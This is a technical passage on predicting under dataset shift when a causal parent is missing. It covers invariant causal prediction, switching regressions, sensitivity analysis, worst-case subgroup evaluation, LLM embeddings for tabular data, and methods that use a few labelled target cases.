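Invariant causal prediction runs a comparison of this type for every subset of the features, and its guarantee against false parents requires the features to include every parent. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference*, point out that if a parent is missing, the variables the method returns are only guaranteed to be ancestors (direct or indirect causes), and only if no dependences cancel exactly. For example, if cold affects gas use only through draughts and nobody recorded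 the draughts, the method may return cold. More often, every subset fails the comparison and the method returns nothing, as on the bike rental data.

### Failed tests and passed tests

Each pattern in the table could also come from a change in the mechanism of $Y$. If only the slope rises, $X$ may have a stronger link to a missing mediator, or $\beta$ may have risen. If only the intercept changes, the environment may be affecting $Y$ directly.

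A missing confounder leaves a slightly more distinctive pattern. In the thermostat model, with all coefficients and the other variances equal to one, the slope and the residual variance are both $1 + \delta$. Towns that differ only in how much people's hours at home vary therefore lie on a straight line in a plot of residual variance against slope. A change in $\beta$ alone would change the slope but not the residual variance. Several environments on such a line would be some evidence for a missing confounder, although $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ could in principle change together in the same way.

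No test can determine whether a parent is missing without restricting what that parent may be. Christiansen and Peters prove that for any set of features, however unstable its relation to $Y$, there is a hidden variable that makes the relation invariant. Their proof lets the hidden variable take a different value for every observation. If it instead takes a different value for each environment, "being in Puerto Rico" becomes a missing parent of income. The claim that some parent is missing is therefore always compatible with a failed invariance test, and it is informative only when the analyst says something about that parent, such as what it is or how many values it has.

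A passed test covers only the shifts that the sources contain. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with four features. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the parents of $Y$, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are its effects:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

All the noise terms have variance one, and so do $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two sources differ only in the mean of $X_1$. The eight sets that contain $X_1$, out of sixteen possible sets, then all pass the test, and four of them lack the parent $X_2$. Invariant causal prediction returns the intersection of all eight, which is $X_1$ alone.

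Suppose the target shifts $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ by $t$. The predictor with $X_1$ alone has risk $2 + t^2$, while the predictor with both parents still has risk 1. Of the eight sets that passed, only $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_4\}$ remain invariant. More data from the same two sources would not have ruled out the other six, because neither source shifted $X_2$ or $X_3$.

### A missing parent with few values

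In the first section, a town that installed efficient boilers changed the mechanism of gas use. We could instead treat the boiler as an unrecorded parent. Each extra degree of cold raises gas use by two units in a house with an old boiler and by one unit in a house with a new one. The town's programme then changes only the share of old boilers and leaves the mechanism unchanged.

If the missing parent $H$ has $\ell$ possible values, the averaging formula becomes a sum:

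$$P_e(Y \mid X = x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \lambda_{j,e}(x)\, P_j(Y \mid X = x), \qquad \lambda_{j,e}(x) = P_e(H = j \mid X = x)$$

Only the weights $\lambda$ depend on the environment. In both towns, the houses scatter around the same two lines, with slope 1 for new boilers and slope 2 for old ones. If half of a town's boilers are old, regardless of climate, a single regression has slope 1.5, and if a fifth are old, it has slope 1.2. An ordinary invariance test would reject this feature because the slopes differ between towns. Christiansen and Peters instead test whether the component lines are the same.

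1. Choose a set of features. In each environment, fit a switching regression, which consists of $\ell$ lines, the noise variance around each and the share of cases that belong to each.
2. Compute a confidence region for the lines and variances in each environment. The shares stay out of the comparison because they may differ. The region also includes the versions with the lines in a different order, since nothing in the data determines which line is "first".
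3. Shrink all the regions together until they no longer have a point in common. The level at which this happens, adjusted for the number of environments, is the $p$-value.
4. Repeat for every set of features, and return the intersection of the accepted sets, as in invariant causal prediction.

As the amount of data grows, the probability that the returned set contains only observed parents is at least $1-\alpha$, even though a parent is missing.

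The method assumes that the environment changes $Y$ only through its parents, including the hidden one. The analyst must fix the number of hidden values in advance, and for each hidden value, $Y$ must be linear in the features with normal noise. The fitting step also assumes that $H$ is independent of the features within an environment, which excludes the thermostat type of confounding. In simulations, Christiansen and Peters let $H$ affect one of the features anyway, and this did little harm. When they replaced the two-valued $H$ with a continuous one, the method mostly returned the empty set. In small samples, the test could reject the true set about half the time, but the complete method kept the rate of false parents below the 5% limit.

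Christiansen and Peters' real example uses satellite data for North America in 2010. The outcome is sun-induced fluorescence, a faint light that plants give off during photosynthesis. The features are incoming sunlight, the light that chlorophyll absorbs, and the plants' overall productivity. Background knowledge suggests that absorbed light is the only direct cause among the three, and its effect differs between croplands and evergreen forests. They removed the vegetation type from the data, used February to July and August to January as the two environments, and averaged the map into coarser cells to get different sample sizes.

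| Sample size | Result |
|---|---|
| Several sizes up to 390 | Absorbed light |
| 436, 797 and 1,045 | Absorbed light and sunlight |
| Above 1,459 | Nothing, every set rejected |

They suggest an explanation for the second row. Absorbed light is an estimate based on how green the land looks from space, so sunlight may contain information about the part that the estimate misses. The last row shows a problem with using any invariance test as a detector. Two real environments are never exactly alike, so with enough data the test rejects everything. An analyst with a large dataset learns more from the size of the differences in slope than from their statistical significance.

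With absorbed light as the feature, the fitted lines also identified the removed vegetation type correctly in more than 95% of map cells. This used all twelve months for each cell and the knowledge that vegetation did not change during the year. A gas supplier could do the same with several winters of readings per house, then forecast each house from its own line. This example is favourable, though, because the researchers chose data with exactly two vegetation types and knew that the missing parent took one of those two values.

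### Bounding the damage

Even without knowing what is missing, an analyst can ask how much harm omitting a parent of a given strength would do. The simplest benchmark is to leave out each observed parent in turn, refit the model in every source environment, and record how much the slopes and risks change.

Suppose $Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\varepsilon$ each have variance one, and the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.6 in region A and 0.2 in region B. A model that uses both parents has risk 1 in both regions. Without $X_2$, the slope of $X_1$ is 1.3 in A and 1.1 in B, and the model fitted in A has risk 1.16 there and 1.28 in B. Leaving out another parent with the same weight as $X_2$ and the same change in correlation would therefore raise the risk in a new region by about 0.28.

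This benchmark is only useful if the missing parent is no stronger than the observed ones, and its correlations no less stable. People often leave a variable out because it is hard to measure, which says nothing about its strength. The benchmark can also be too small for two other reasons:

- Another feature may replace the one left out. Dropping infant mortality from the fertility data would change little if under-five mortality stayed in, so near-duplicates should go together.
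- The missing parent may already distort the benchmark. Suppose $X_2$ and $Z$ both have weight 1 and variance 1, with correlation $-0.8$. Without $Z$, the fitted coefficient of $X_2$ is 0.2, so dropping $X_2$ looks almost harmless although its true effect is five times as large.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, replace the two unknowns in the omitted-variable formula, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, with numbers that are easier to judge. One is the share of the variance of $X$ that $Z$ explains beyond the other features, $R^2_X$. The other is the share of the remaining variance of $Y$ that $Z$ explains once $X$ and the other features are in the model, $R^2_Y$. These are partial $R^2$ values, and they determine the size of the bias exactly:

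$$|\gamma\delta| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\, R^2_X}{1 - R^2_X}} \times \frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y \text{ given } X \text{ and the other features})}{\mathrm{sd}(X \text{ given the other features})}$$

Here the standard deviations are those of the regression residuals. In the earlier example, with a fitted slope of 1.8, residual variance 1.36 and $\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$, if the two shares are equal, both would have to be about 0.76 for $X$ to have no effect. Cinelli and Hazlett call this number the robustness value. An analyst can compare it with the partial $R^2$ of the strongest observed feature to see whether a $Z$ this strong is plausible.

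A forecaster needs more than this, because the slope in the target depends on $\delta_t$, which the source data do not constrain. Suppose $Z$ explains at most 20% of each variance. The bias in the source is then at most 0.26. If the 20% limit and both standard deviations are the same in the target, the two slopes differ by at most 0.52, and using the wrong slope adds at most 0.27 to the risk. The forecaster cannot use the data to check the 20% limit or whether it also holds in the target. The calculation also assumes that $\beta$ is the same in both environments and that the relation is linear.

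Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use a method that does not require linearity. They keep the model fixed and search the evaluation data for the subgroup where it performs worst. The analyst names some variables whose distribution may change and others whose distribution must stay the same, and picks a subgroup size. In a hospital, for example, the rate at which doctors order a test might change while the mix of patients stays the same. The method then selects, among patients with the same characteristics, those with the largest expected error.

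Suppose doctors order the test for half of the patients at random, and the average error is 0.1 with the test and 0.3 without it. The overall error is 0.2. The worst 80% of cases include everyone without the test, so their average error is 0.225, and in the worst half it is 0.3. With many variables, the method uses machine learning to estimate the expected errors, then adds a correction so that mistakes in these estimates do not bias the result much.

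This evaluation assumes that the distribution of the outcome given the named variables does not change. That assumption fails when a parent is missing and its distribution shifts, so the evaluation cannot detect this problem if its data lack the parent. It works well for a parent that the data contain and the model ignores. The analyst can declare $Z$ changeable and $X$ fixed, and the method then varies $P(Z \mid X)$, the weights in the averaging formula. For example, suppose $Y = X + Z + \varepsilon$, where $X$, $Z$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. The predictor $f(X) = X$ then has a risk of 2 overall, 2.86 in the worst half and 4.25 in the worst fifth.

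Subbaswamy and colleagues stress that the data limit which shifts the method can examine. The method can make cases in the data more or less common, but it cannot evaluate situations that never occur there, such as intensive care in records from an emergency department. If the subgroup is one fifth of the data, no type of case can become more than five times as common.

### Measuring the parent or describing the target

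The most direct remedy is to record the missing variable, as Liu and colleagues did with English ability. It is cheaper than it may seem, because the target needs no outcomes. In the linear model,

$$E_t[Y \mid X] = \beta X + \gamma E_t[Z \mid X]$$

If one source has data on $X$, $Z$ and $Y$, the forecaster can estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ there. In the target, the forecaster then needs to inspect only some of the houses for draughts and regress the results on the coldness of the winter. With 100 houses and variances of one, this gives the target's dependence slope with a standard error of about 0.1. The forecaster can then use the corrected slope for the uninspected houses. This assumes that $X$ and $Z$ are all the parents, or at least that whatever else is missing has a stable distribution.

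If nobody can measure the variable, general knowledge about the target may partly replace it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried to obtain such knowledge from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. They wrote each census record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used the model to convert these into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers representing their meaning. A small neural network then predicted the outcome from the embedding. They tested this on the income, mobility and public insurance tasks, using every ordered pair of 51 states or equivalent areas as source and target, for 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total.

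Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the embedding method came ahead of methods that use the ordinary table, such as boosted trees. It counts only the pairs where the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on 32 target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

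Even the results in the first column depend on target labels, because the researchers used 32 labelled target cases to choose each method's settings. Fine-tuning needs 32 more. To check whether the extra labels alone explained the gain, Zeng and colleagues also used all 64 cases to choose the settings, and fine-tuning still did better on mobility and public insurance.

On public insurance, fine-tuning raised performance by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where the Y|X shift was stronger. Adding a second embedding, made from Wikipedia's text about the state's economy, raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines false alarms and missed cases) by another 1.4 points on average and 1.7 points over the worst 500 pairs.

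The embeddings probably do not supply the missing parent. An embedding of a person's record is computed from the recorded features, so it adds no information about that person. The Wikipedia text does add information, but, like the state policies in the previous section, it is the same for everyone in a state, so a model trained on one state cannot learn its effect. More likely, the embeddings give the network a better starting point, from which a few target labels can correct it. Zeng and colleagues note that finding the right description of a state takes considerable effort.

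### A few labelled target cases

Using labels from the target is the only remedy here that does not require knowing what is missing. A forecaster can use them to choose among predictors trained on the source, such as one for each feature set that passed an invariance test. Kostin and colleagues show how many labels this takes for linear regression.

The obvious method is to pick the predictor with the lowest error on the $n$ target cases. With $M$ candidates, the usual guarantee is that the chosen one is worse than the best by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M / n}$. For large $M$ this is often worse than ignoring the source and fitting all $d$ coefficients on the target cases, which costs a multiple of $d/n$. Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure that improves on both:

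1. Split the target cases into two halves. On the first half, fit a regression that uses no source data.
2. Discard every source predictor whose forecasts differ from this regression by more than its own uncertainty, which is of order $d/n$. If none is left, use the regression.
3. On the second half, combine the remaining predictors into a weighted average, and discard those whose forecasts are further from it than a multiple of $\log M / n$, where $M$ now counts only the remaining ones.
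4. Repeat the third step until it discards nothing more, and use the average. If a round would discard everything, use the predictor closest to the average.

The result is at most a constant factor worse than the target-only regression. It also matches the best candidate if that candidate is nearly as good as the best linear predictor in the target and every other candidate is worse by at least the order of $\log M / n$. Ten times as many labels can therefore detect a gap one tenth the size, whereas the simple method would need a hundred times as many. The guarantee assumes bounded variables, plenty of source data and somewhat more target labels than features.

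Kostin and colleagues prove that when two candidates differ in target risk by $\Delta$, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one with fewer than about $1/\Delta$ labels. When $\Delta$ is too small for the available labels, however, picking the wrong candidate raises target risk only slightly. It is an open question whether the $\log M$ factor is also unavoidable with more candidates.

Causal knowledge reduces the number of feature subsets to consider. Without it, an analyst has to consider all $2^d$ subsets, and since $\log 2^d \approx 0.69d$, choosing among them can take about as many labels as fitting the coefficients from scratch. Large shifts also help. In the four-feature example, the risks of predictors based on unstable sets grow with $t^2$, so a few labels are enough to reject them. In Kostin and colleagues' simulations of that example, four labels were too few at medium shifts,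 and eight did much better. At large shifts, even the search over all subsets found the best stable predictor.

All of this requires a good candidate set, and there may not be one when a parent is missing. Kostin and colleagues had this problem when they predicted the activity of one human gene from that of nine others. Many unmeasured variables influence these genes, and none of the candidate sets passed the invariance test, so they fell back on all 512 subsets of the nine genes.

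The unit-variance model from the section on worst-case error illustrates how much a missing candidate can increase risk. Let $\gamma = \sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho_s = 0.8$. The forecaster can either choose between the source fit and the causal coefficient by their errors on 40 target cases, or estimate a new slope from the same 40 cases. The table gives each method's risk in excess of that of the best possible slope, using a normal approximation for the choice in the first method.

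| Target correlation | Source fit | $\beta X$ | Better of the two on 40 cases | New slope from 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

When the correlation is zero, $\beta X$ is exactly right and choosing between the candidates works well. When it is 0.35, neither candidate is right, and choosing with 40 labeled cases finds the better one only 59% of the time. Refitting is then a better use of the labels, and on average it beats both candidates with 18 or more labels. Refitting the whole model takes more labels when there are many features.

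A compromise is to keep the source model and correct only part of it. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, add a linear correction to the source model's forecast. They estimate it on $n$ labelled target examples, with a penalty that sets most of its coefficients to zero. If only $a$ of $K$ coefficients need correcting, the squared error of the estimated correction is of order $a \log K / n$. Ignoring constants, this is about $9/n$ for two coefficients out of 100, compared with $100/n$ for a complete refit.

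Lyu and colleagues also use the non-zero corrections to identify which features changed their relation to the outcome. If a parent is missing, the corrections in the linear model are $\gamma(\delta_t - \delta_s)$, so they mark features whose link to the missing parent changed, even when their own effects did not. They may also mark features that are unrelated to the missing parent. In the earlier example with two correlated features, where only $X_1$ was correlated with $Z$, leaving out $Z$ changed both coefficients. If that correlation exists only in the target, the method will correct $X_2$ as well, although $X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Z$.

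On medical data, the method showed that respiratory failure became a weaker predictor of hospitalisation with COVID-19 after the Omicron variant appeared. Either the disease or the mix of patients may have changed, the latter in something the records lack, such as immunity from earlier infections. The correction would improve forecasts in both cases, but recording immunity would make the old model's relation stable again only in the second.
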